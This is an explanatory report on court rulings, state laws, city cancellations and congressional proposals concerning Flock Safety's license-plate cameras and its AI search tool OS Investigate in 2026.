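The closest legal parallel to a pattern search is the geofence warrant. Police draw a boundary around a crime scene and require a company to hand over data on the phones inside it at the time. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since changed how it stores the data and says it can no longer respond to these warrants.

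In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police had no suspect. A magistrate approved a warrant that worked in steps:

1. Google gave police nameless location data for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the boundary.
3. Police chose three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

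On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search, but sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the last two steps were unlawful because officers, not a judge, chose whom to examine more closely. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had gone further in 2024, holding that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Constitution forbids.

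Parts of the majority opinion would help drivers. The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan answered that a short time limit does little to protect privacy when police can pick the hours they want from "an all-encompassing database". She also wrote that any place that later interests police, including the site of a protest march, "has effectively been surveilled" all along. An officer running a pattern search on plate records makes the same kind of selection.

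Other parts of Kagan's opinion help the police. She distinguished Knotts partly because the beeper in that case had followed a car only on public roads, a fact she called "crucial" to that decision. Phone records, by contrast, can place someone inside a home or a doctor's office. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* relies on this difference and argues that plate readers make "discrete observations" of vehicles in public.

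Drivers may also have fewer than six votes. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the ground that Chatrie owned his location history and could edit, export or delete it. Drivers have no such control over Flock's records, so Gorsuch's reasoning would be hard to extend to those records. Without his vote, a challenge to plate readers would need all five justices in the majority.

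### The Norfolk lawsuit

Most plate-reader rulings come from criminal cases in which defendants ask judges to exclude evidence. The Institute for Justice instead sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, in October 2024 on behalf of two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington. Courthouse News reports that Norfolk had 176 Flock cameras, which recorded Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times over four months in 2025.

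In a 2025 ruling that let the drivers' case proceed, quoted by the Institute for Justice (2025), Judge Mark Davis wrote that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy. But on January 27, 2026, after seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city, finding that the drivers had not shown that the cameras could track "the whole of a person's movements". Davis accepted that plate readers might one day become too intrusive, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today", according to *Angry Norfolk residents lose lawsuit to stop Flock license plate scanners*.

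The numbers support both sides. Schmidt's car appeared about four times a day, while Google's Location History typically logged a phone 720 times a day, so four months of his sightings amount to less than one day of phone records. But four sightings a day add up to more than 80 over three weeks, and the research on unicity found that a handful of records can single out a driver. Sightings can also show where a driver works and when he usually goes home.

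The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit. Their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on April 13, and several groups filed supporting briefs a week later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) argued that police combine plate records with other data to infer people's identities. In its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the Policing Project asks the court to treat the whole program as a search because of what the technology can do.

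Chatrie came out after Davis's ruling, so the appeals court has guidance that he lacked, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out. The judges must also apply their own court's Baltimore decision. The appeal still appears to be pending as of early December 2026. A win for the drivers would bind federal courts in five states. It would probably require a warrant for at least some of the camera records OS Investigate searches, but it would not settle what the tool may do.

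### Other rulings on plate readers

In a press release, *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), Flock counted more than 30 courts that had found no Fourth Amendment search. Many of those cases involved very few sightings. An Ohio federal opinion excerpted in *N.D.Ohio*, a legal blog post, lists earlier cases with two images, three locations, and five or six results. The Ohio judge admitted the evidence before him but called it "a qualitative leap forward" from most of those cases, and warned that such evidence was at risk without a warrant. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge called the question "close and difficult".

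Criminal cases tend to leave out the other drivers whose records a query returns, because defendants can generally object only to violations of their own rights. In United States v. Martin, a 2024 Virginia case, the court found no search because the database held only three photographs of Martin's car from the relevant 30 days, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough For* (2024). But the Ohio opinion notes that one Flock query in that case returned the maximum of 2,500 results, nearly all of which must have been sightings of other people's cars. Nobody in court spoke for those drivers, and the same would happen if a pattern search returned 10,000 innocent drivers and one thief.

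On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled the other way in United States v. Kyle, a drug-trafficking case. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) reports that a Tulsa County deputy had searched a car's history when his only reason for suspicion was its California plate. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search, although he had not seen a violation. The search returned a month of records with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill excluded the evidence. Smalley's *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (2026) explains that she relied heavily on Chatrie, but that her ruling does not bind other courts.

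The next day, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis held that Flock's database shows a car at only one moment, and that a court "may not speculate" about what Flock's system might later do. Jones (2026) reports in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* that a Texas man convicted after five armed robberies filed an appeal in October that raises the same question.

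Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads recent federal and state cases as indicating that the cameras are unconstitutional. According to *Reason*, challengers still face long odds, and most rulings so far have gone against them. But many of the older rulings depended on how few sightings police had obtained, and *Chatrie* weakens that argument. The public-roads argument survives, and the appeals courts will have to decide whether it is enough by itself.

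Lewis's refusal to speculate would also matter less in a case where police had used OS Investigate, because a judge could consider the tool's pattern searches, associate lists and workups without guessing about the future.

### One plate's history

The argument for requiring a warrant is that an officer who asks for every stored sighting of the plate XMP1289 is choosing one person's past from a database that covers everyone, as in Carpenter and Chatrie. Without a warrant, the deputy in Kyle needed only an out-of-state plate and two vague phrases to see a month of travel.

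The argument against requiring a warrant is that every record shows a car on a public road, with long gaps between sightings. A few photographs reveal much less than a phone that reports its position every two minutes. This argument is persuasive for a car seen three times in a month.

A rule based on the number of sightings would be harder to apply, because an officer doesn't know how many a search will return until after running it, and the Court said in Chatrie that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". A limit based on time would be easier to follow. Courts could allow officers to search the hour after a robbery without a warrant but require one to search a whole month. That would resemble the grace period that the Court rejected for phones, though judges might accept it for cars because they are driven on public roads.

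Requiring a warrant would not greatly burden most real investigations. A detective who knows that a particular car left a robbery can usually show a judge why its movements matter, and police can act without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping. The requirement would mainly stop searches like the deputy's.

### The 14-day witness prompt

The witness prompt is much closer to a geofence, because it starts with a place and a time and returns whoever was there. It is also broader than the search in Chatrie, where the first step of the warrant covered one hour within 150 meters of a known crime. If an officer chose a three-hour evening window, the prompt would cover a total of 42 hours across a whole neighborhood. Google also withheld names until the last step, while this search returns plates immediately, and the tool can then look up their owners.

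Police would answer that an officer could stand on a corner every evening and write down plates without a warrant. The list also shows little about any one driver except that he often passes through the neighborhood, which is far from a full record of his movements. Under the Norfolk ruling, that would probably be enough for the police to win.

But this answer covers only one driver at a time, and part of the concern in Carpenter was surveillance that "runs against everyone". It also assumes that police could do the same work by hand, which would take an officer at every camera for two weeks, starting before police knew they wanted the information.

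If courts required a warrant, no judge could properly approve the prompt as written, because it names no crime and so provides no probable cause. An officer would have to specify an incident and limit the search to the area and hours around it. Looking for witnesses would not in itself prevent approval, since the police in Midlothian told the magistrate that the data might help them find some.

### The associate list

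An associate list starts from one target, and police may already have probable cause to look at that driver's records, but they usually have none for the other people on the list. The argument for requiring a warrant is that the search aims to learn whom someone spends time with. In Chatrie, the Court quoted an earlier opinion's warning that even short monitoring can reveal a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations". A judge could limit the search to the night of a crime, which would also remove most of the commuters from the list.

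One argument against requiring a warrant is that a co-appearance is only two cars passing a camera in public, and an officer beside the road could have noticed both. Police have always been free to watch whom a suspect meets. A warrant requirement could also slow a detective who needs to find a getaway car quickly. A less accurate list also reveals less about anyone's real relationships, but to argue this, police would have to question the accuracy of their own tool.

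Whether or not police need a warrant to run the search, its results alone would not justify a stop or arrest. In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), police with a warrant to search a bar and its bartender also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that being near a suspect does not by itself give police probable cause to search someone. Being seen three times within two minutes of a suspect's car is weaker evidence than sitting in the same bar as a suspect.

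Even if a court found one of these searches unlawful, prosecutors might still be able to use the evidence to convict the defendant. Under the good-faith exception, judges can admit evidence when officers reasonably believed they were following the law. Officers in a state where courts have repeatedly approved plate-reader searches have a good claim to this exception.

### Freedom of association

A search that is lawful under the Fourth Amendment may still raise a First Amendment problem. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the state demanded the names and addresses of the civil rights group's members in Alabama. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats. The Supreme Court ruled that the group could keep its list private, because fear of exposure may keep people from joining.

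If police ran an associate search on a protest organizer, the results might serve as a partial membership list. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, the group could refuse to hand over its list and go to court. With OS Investigate, police could compile a list without asking anyone, and the people on it might never find out.

The obstacle is proving harm. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), people who objected to the Army's monitoring of lawful political activity lost because the only harm they claimed was that the program's existence discouraged them from speaking. A member of a congregation who only suspected that police had searched for its cars would probably lose for the same reason. She would have a better case with evidence that people had stopped attending, or with an audit log entry showing that police had targeted her group, so the log is important to this right as well as to catching stalkers.

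Police sometimes have to investigate crimes at protests and places of worship, and the First Amendment does not forbid it. In a 2021 case about charity donors, the Supreme Court held that when the government compels disclosure, it must tailor the demand narrowly to an important interest. If courts applied the same test here, a search for the cars near an assault during a march could pass, but a search for the organizer's 20 closest associates probably could not.

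### Buying identity data without a warrant

OS Investigate's commercial databases raise a separate question, because police or their supplier can buy the data. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979. In Carpenter, the Court refused to extend it to phone locations. Techdirt describes some agencies that then began buying location data from brokers instead of getting warrants.

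Most of the information in a workup is less sensitive than a location history. Police have long looked up addresses and phone numbers without a warrant, and federal law lets them use motor-vehicle registrations for their work, so a court would probably allow a single lookup in a commercial database. A full workup combined with the person's movements is a harder case, particularly if police made one for everyone on a list.

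Chatrie did not settle whether police need a warrant to buy location data, since the police there had demanded the data instead of buying it. According to *Flock off*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, EFF and the Institute for Justice think the ruling could affect purchases from brokers. Their reasoning has some force, because if the harm comes from the government learning where someone went, paying for the information doesn't reduce it. The government can answer that anyone may buy what is openly for sale, but this is less convincing when a broker sells a product only to police.

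In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict police purchases of certain personal data that would otherwise require a court's permission to obtain. The law mainly targets sensitive data such as location and electronic communications, so it may not cover ordinary address histories.

### What state laws add

State laws can restrict plate readers even where courts find no constitutional problem. In 2024, an Oklahoma state judge excluded Flock evidence because of state privacy statutes and a 2016 law on uninsured drivers, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024). The judge did not need to decide whether a camera had tracked the whole of a person's movements.

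The table summarizes four states' main plate-reader statutes as they stood at the end of 2025.

| State | Retention | Sharing | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Three minutes, with exceptions such as a match to a wanted vehicle | Only records that fall within an exception | Mainly checking plates against lists |
| Virginia | 21 days, with exceptions such as evidence in a case | Other Virginia police agencies; outside agencies generally need a court order or warrant | Investigating suspected crimes, missing people and trafficking, plus certain alerts |
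| California | No general limit; 60 days for the highway patrol, with exceptions | Public agencies in California | Those the agency lists in its published policy |
| Illinois | No limit in its sharing statute | Outside agencies must promise not to use the data for abortion or immigration enforcement | Any except those two |

Several of these statutes would cover a language model, though none was written for one. California defines a plate-reader system as a searchable database produced by the cameras, so an officer who searches that database through OS Investigate is still using the system. Agencies must also log the plate "or other data elements" used in each search, so for a pattern search they would log the place and period.

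Virginia's law, which took effect in July 2025, defines a query broadly enough to include a search by date, time or location, so police can't avoid the law by leaving out the plate. They need reasonable suspicion that a crime has occurred. The witness prompt, as written, would not meet this requirement because it names no crime. But the suspicion need not concern a particular driver, so after a series of shoplifting reports, police could run the shop search and receive thousands of innocent people's plates without breaking this rule. Data from all 14 days covered by the witness prompt would still be available under the law's 21-day limit.

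The law also bars police from using plate readers to track people for their lawful speech. The ban could block an associate search aimed at a protest organizer, though an officer might state a different purpose.

Virginia's deletion rule covers data that a plate-reader system collects or generates, but it is less clear whether that includes the tool's own output. Flock calls OS Investigate a separate product, so a department might argue that it can keep an associate list or a written workup after day 21 because a different system produced it. A court could reject that argument, since the list would contain the same sightings. Legislators could prevent the dispute by applying the deletion rule to anything derived from the camera records, unless police need it as evidence in a particular case.

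## What the report added to the 2026 opposition to Flock cameras

WIRED published its article on OS Investigate on August 18, 2026. By then, opponents of Flock's cameras had been campaigning for more than a year and cities were cancelling contracts. The article gave journalists and civil liberties groups something new to object to, but few if any local governments seem to have cited the tool when they ended a contract. Most gave older reasons, such as police misuse or other agencies' access to local data.

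### Immigration and abortion searches

The early complaints were about who could search the cameras. In August 2025, two House Democrats, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), wrote to Flock about its plate readers and cited the Texas search that police had logged with the words "had an abortion".

Immigration searches caused Flock more trouble with cities. Local police had been sharing Flock data and search results with federal immigration agencies, according to *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, an ACLU article by Marlow and Stanley (2026). Flock replied that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no direct access to its cameras or data. That reply did not address cities whose records were reaching ICE through another police department.

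Santa Cruz, California, which had eight cameras, ended its contract over data-sharing violations, Fortune (2026) reported in March. The council voted to leave even though Flock had told the city that the violations had stopped, that it had turned off its national search tool for California agencies, and that it had added filters to block immigration searches.

By May 2026, the project Ban Flock Cameras had counted 82 terminated contracts since August 2021, according to Common Dreams. Thirty-nine of those terminations came in the first five months of 2026.

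### What Flock told city councils

In April 2026, as the city council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, was considering a Flock contract, a member asked whether the system made heat maps of a vehicle's past movements. Flock's chief information security officer said it did not "create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". The council approved the contract, learned the next morning that the answer was wrong, and revoked its approval the same day.

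Flock later acknowledged that the system does produce a heat map, which shows where cameras have photographed a vehicle over as much as a month. It called the dispute "a minor nuance". The council member had asked about vehicles, so the answer should have been yes, even though a set of photographs differs from a continuous record of a person's movements. Marlow and Stanley call the answer a lie. It may have been, but their account doesn't establish that the officer knew about the feature.

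They also describe a dispute in Loveland, Colorado, where the police chief worried that federal agents were using his town's data. Flock told him the agents no longer had access, and Langley told the press the company had no federal contracts. Flock then had to admit to pilot projects with Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Homeland Security. Langley said the company had "communicated poorly".

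These disputes affected how people received WIRED's article. Six months before the Oshkosh meeting, Langley had shown police chiefs a tool for finding patterns of movement. The security officer's answer about patterns concerned the plate readers, and Flock treats the tool as a separate product, so the company could say his answer didn't cover it. To get a useful answer, a council therefore has to ask about every product that can search its cameras' records.

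### Destroyed cameras and August protests

Some opponents attacked the cameras. The Guardian counted at least 33 incidents in 23 states. The Next Web reported that one Minnesota town's Flock cameras had disappeared overnight. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes social media videos that explain how to saw discreetly through a metal pole. Langley said people were being "amped up" to commit a felony without knowing it was one, and that anyone with concerns should take them to their city council.

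Vandalism also influenced a few official decisions. Someone stole a camera from an intersection in Cave Creek, Arizona, and the town listed the theft among its reasons for leaving Flock. The village of Greenport, New York, decided not to renew after vandalism and an intense public debate.

WIRED's article appeared on August 18, during a week of action that opponents had called for August 16 to 22. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of people protested outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta in mid-August. The campaign group DeFlock said 30 protests were planned across Georgia that week. On August 17, Atlanta's mayor ordered a 30-day review of how the city used the cameras, after several cases of police abuse nearby.

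### Who cited OS Investigate

The press picked up the article the next day. *New Flock AI tool allows cops to search for suspects* (Corvin, 2026) covered the tool by name, as did Engadget, Gizmodo and others. Lawyers and analysts at the ACLU criticized the tool, as did the New York group S.T.O.P.

Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders came closest to describing OS Investigate. On August 26, eight days after WIRED's report, he promised legislation to stop "Flock and AI mass surveillance". *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he also described newer technology that can link a photographed person or car to phone numbers, relatives and court records. Most of that fits the tool WIRED described, but it also fits Flock Nova, and Gioino's account of the statement doesn't mention either product.

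Other politicians spoke about AI more generally. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he didn't want a "digital AI surveillance state". Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Flock on the same day as Sanders's statement. In a letter included in his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), Hawley objects to companies using AI to pool camera records in a national database. But his examples are of officers who misused ordinary searches and drivers whom police wrongly suspected, and he doesn't mention WIRED or OS Investigate.

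Even specialists often used other examples. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), published 12 days after WIRED's article, quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology on how AI was changing plate readers. His quoted examples are Flock's keyword searches, facial recognition in city camera networks and the Border Patrol's pattern program.

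On August 18, the day the article appeared, Flock removed a setting that had let some officers search other agencies' cameras without giving any reason. The article may not have prompted the change, since Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon writes that Flock made it shortly after his office asked about the setting.

The best evidence on local decisions is a database of cancellations that the Institute for Justice (2026) launched on August 26. Nearly 90 of its entries are from September and October 2026, and none mentions OS Investigate. The closest is from Avon, Colorado, where the council voted 4–3 to cancel after residents raised concerns about data security and "the use of AI". Each entry is only about a sentence long, so council members may have discussed the tool without the database mentioning it. The meeting minutes would show whether they did.

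A council may have had good reasons not to cite the report. Flock was testing the tool with only a few agencies, and most councils were voting on cameras that their own police already used. Misuse by officers was also easier to explain to voters, because an officer who tracks his former girlfriend has an obvious victim. Nobody has publicly identified anyone harmed by OS Investigate.

Public opinion had turned against plate readers by late August, but the polls can't show how much WIRED's article contributed. Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) compares two YouGov surveys, taken a year apart, about police use of plate readers in people's own communities. Support fell from 45% to 38%, while opposition rose from 33% to 46%. The second survey took place about a week after the article, but much else had happened since the first.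 *Reason* attributes the shift partly to revelations of police abuse. Semafor's *Politicians criticize Flock cameras ahead of midterms* (2026) also traces the August criticism to officers who allegedly used the data to follow former partners and romantic interests.

### How many contracts ended

Three groups have published counts, and each uses a different method.

| Who counted | Total | Period | What the count includes |
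|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | 82 | August 2021 to May 2026 | Terminated Flock contracts |
| Secure Justice | 214 | 2021 to late August 2026 | Flock contracts that agencies terminated, suspended or declined to renew |
| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | Contracts with any plate-reader company that local governments cancelled or declined to renew; no pauses or changes of supplier |

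The *Flock Termination Tracker*, kept by the Oakland anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, lists 90 of its 214 terminations in August 2026, four times as many as in July. It uses the approximate date of the vote, announcement or news report, so the August jump reflects when officials decided to leave rather than when the cameras stopped recording. The *Washington Post*'s report on misuse, WIRED's article and a spending order by the governor of Texas all came out that month, so a monthly total can't separate their effects.

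The Institute for Justice's figure is the most recent. DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) reports that San Diego's council has since voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, so the number in early December is probably higher. However, the institute's total may be slightly too high because its database lists the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. Even if all 284 governments had been Flock customers, they would be only about 6% of the more than 5,000 communities that the company says use its products.

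Some of those cameras are still running. Richmond, Virginia, has decided not to renew its contract, which lasts until July 2027. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that police departments elsewhere have unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down.

Flock says it is still growing. Spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but Flock would not give the number of new customers. By then, Secure Justice had counted 165 terminations and other contract actions that year. Ten times that would be 1,650 new partnerships in eight months, or about a third of all the communities Flock serves. Flock's chief executive, however, has said that the company rarely adds new cities.

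One explanation is that Flock counts only nonrenewals. About two-thirds of the Institute for Justice's entries for September and October are early terminations, in which a government left before its contract expired. If Flock leaves those out, its ratio omits most of its losses. "Partnerships" might also include extra products that existing customers bought. Neither Secure Justice nor the Institute for Justice counts renewals, so it is hard to tell how many cities considered leaving but stayed.

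### Why cities left, and why some stayed

The table groups some of the reasons in the Institute for Justice's database.

| Reason | Where officials gave it |
|---|---|
| Residents' privacy concerns | Crystal, Minnesota; Wilmington, Massachusetts |
| Outside agencies' access to local data | Hutto, Texas; city of Newburgh, New York |
| Police misuse | Sterling, Illinois; Milwaukee County, Wisconsin |
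| Cost or lost state funding | Itasca County, Minnesota; Hewitt, Texas |
| A state ban on cameras beside state roads | Panama City and Live Oak, Florida |
| Fewer neighbors left to share data with | Richmond, Virginia |

Some decisions depended on how Flock treated its customers. Maries County, Missouri, for example, ended its contract after company officials missed a meeting.

According to accounts of WIRED's article, Mountain View, California, and Bandera, Texas, had cancelled or reconsidered their contracts. The article can't have caused those decisions, since it mentioned them. The Next Web gives no reason for either decision. Landes, in *Flock Safety Cameras Made a Georgia Suburb a Surveillance Nightmare*, attributes Mountain View's cancellation to unauthorized federal access to its data.

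Tempe, Arizona, shut off its plate readers on August 26 after Mayor Corey Woods concluded that "the risk of misuse is too great". The city's monthly audits had found no misuse, and Woods said the cameras had helped officers do their jobs. His concern could also apply to OS Investigate, and a description of what the tool could do might be enough to change the vote of a council that shares it, even without evidence of misuse. But Gioino's account of Tempe's decision doesn't mention OS Investigate.

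Cave Creek, a more conservative town nearby, dropped Flock three hours later. Its main objection was that outside agencies could search the town's records, and officials saw no way to guarantee residents' privacy once data was shared outside the town.

Richmond's mayor said the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. Cancellations could spread, because each one makes the network less useful to the cities that remain. Losing cameras would also weaken OS Investigate, which needs several cameras to record a car before it can find a pattern.

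Other places kept their cameras. The town of Newburgh continued to use Flock after the neighboring city of Newburgh voted to leave. On September 8, police in Dunwoody, Georgia, showed reporters how the system's searches and alerts work and what safeguards limit them, according to WSB-TV's *How does Flock work?* (2026). Todd Chamberlain, the police chief of Aurora, Colorado, told GBH that the worst cases get attention while the best ones don't. As an example of the best, he cited a Denver case in which a thief drove off in an idling car with a 14-month-old inside.

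When Tempe left, Flock similarly argued that without the cameras, cases would take longer to solve and a missing child might not get home. Those risks matter, but they do little to justify searches that start without a crime.

### State orders and bills in Congress

Two Republican governors acted faster than Congress. On August 28, Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. His press secretary cited police misuse, including the case of a Lufkin officer indicted on 100 felony charges. At the time, the Texas Tribune was about to report that a state agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on a Flock network. Three days after Abbott acted, Florida's transportation department banned all brands of plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis objected to the government tracking where people drive.

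The most detailed proposal in Congress is the Flock-Off Act, H.R. 10221, which Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, announced on September 2. Five other Republicans and one Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, joined him as sponsors. According to the announcement from Massie's office, *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce the "Flock-Off Act" to Defund Surveillance State Cameras* (2026), the bill would bar federal money for plate readers and biometric cameras, except for tolls and for cameras within a mile of the northern and southern borders. State and local agencies would have 180 days to stop operating federally funded systems or lose further money from the same program.

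The bill would also bar federal money for subscriptions, databases and data-sharing arrangements connected to the cameras. This ban would probably cover OS Investigate, since the tool searches camera records. But an agency that paid for its cameras and software with local money could keep using it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Flock-Off Act (Massie) | End most federal funding for plate readers | Introduced in the House, September 2026 |
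| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | Set basic safeguards for AI-powered cameras | Announced after a September 23 hearing |
| Sanders's bill | Stop "Flock and AI mass surveillance" | Promised on August 26 |

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Josh Hawley's hearing was called "Always Watching: Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network". He invited the chief executives of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, but all four declined, according to his office's press releases. Flock instead sent a letter agreeing that Congress should create a federal framework for the technology. At the hearing, Marlow brought concerns about tools like OS Investigate to the Senate with a hypothetical about an officer asking an AI to pick out suspicious vehicles.

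The cameras also became a campaign issue. Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026) describes a video in which Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, linked his Republican opponent to Flock. He posted it the day after WIRED's article, but the remarks Axios quotes are about the spread of the cameras.

### Flock's business and its rivals

Lost contracts probably contributed to the layoffs that Flock announced in December, though the company was also putting more emphasis on drones. Langley had told the All-In podcast in August that drones were Flock's fastest-growing business.

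A city that leaves Flock can still buy plate readers from another company. Centers (2026) points out in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that Flock has many competitors. The Next Web reports that Axon is connecting its plate readers to a platform that police use to follow events as they happen. Motorola bought the company that offered police an "associate analysis" years before OS Investigate. Neither Axon nor Motorola is known to offer the same prewritten prompts, but a city could get a similar associate search from its next supplier.

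In a letter to Axon, Hawley (2026) wrote that Flock "does not stand alone". The 161 mistaken alerts in Los Angeles support this because they came from Axon's cameras, although Hawley blamed Flock for them in his letter to that company. The Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew with Flock, mainly because of a dispute over who owned the data, but by early September they were negotiating with the company again.

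It is unclear how many agencies have switched suppliers, because the Institute for Justice leaves such changes out of its count. Several cities have refused to replace Flock with another supplier. Englewood, Colorado, cancelled its Flock contract and rejected a proposal to install Axon cameras. Albany, California, voted against Motorola readers three days before its Flock contract expired, and Tempe said it would not hire a replacement.

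Columbia, Missouri, may switch to another supplier. Its mayor, Barbara Buffaloe, wants a better alternative to Flock, according to DeFlock The USA's *Columbia’s Mayor Wants Better Than Flock. What Does That Mean?* (2026). If the city switches, the new contract should specify which searches police may run, including pattern searches and associate lists, and require the council's approval before the supplier adds new types of search.
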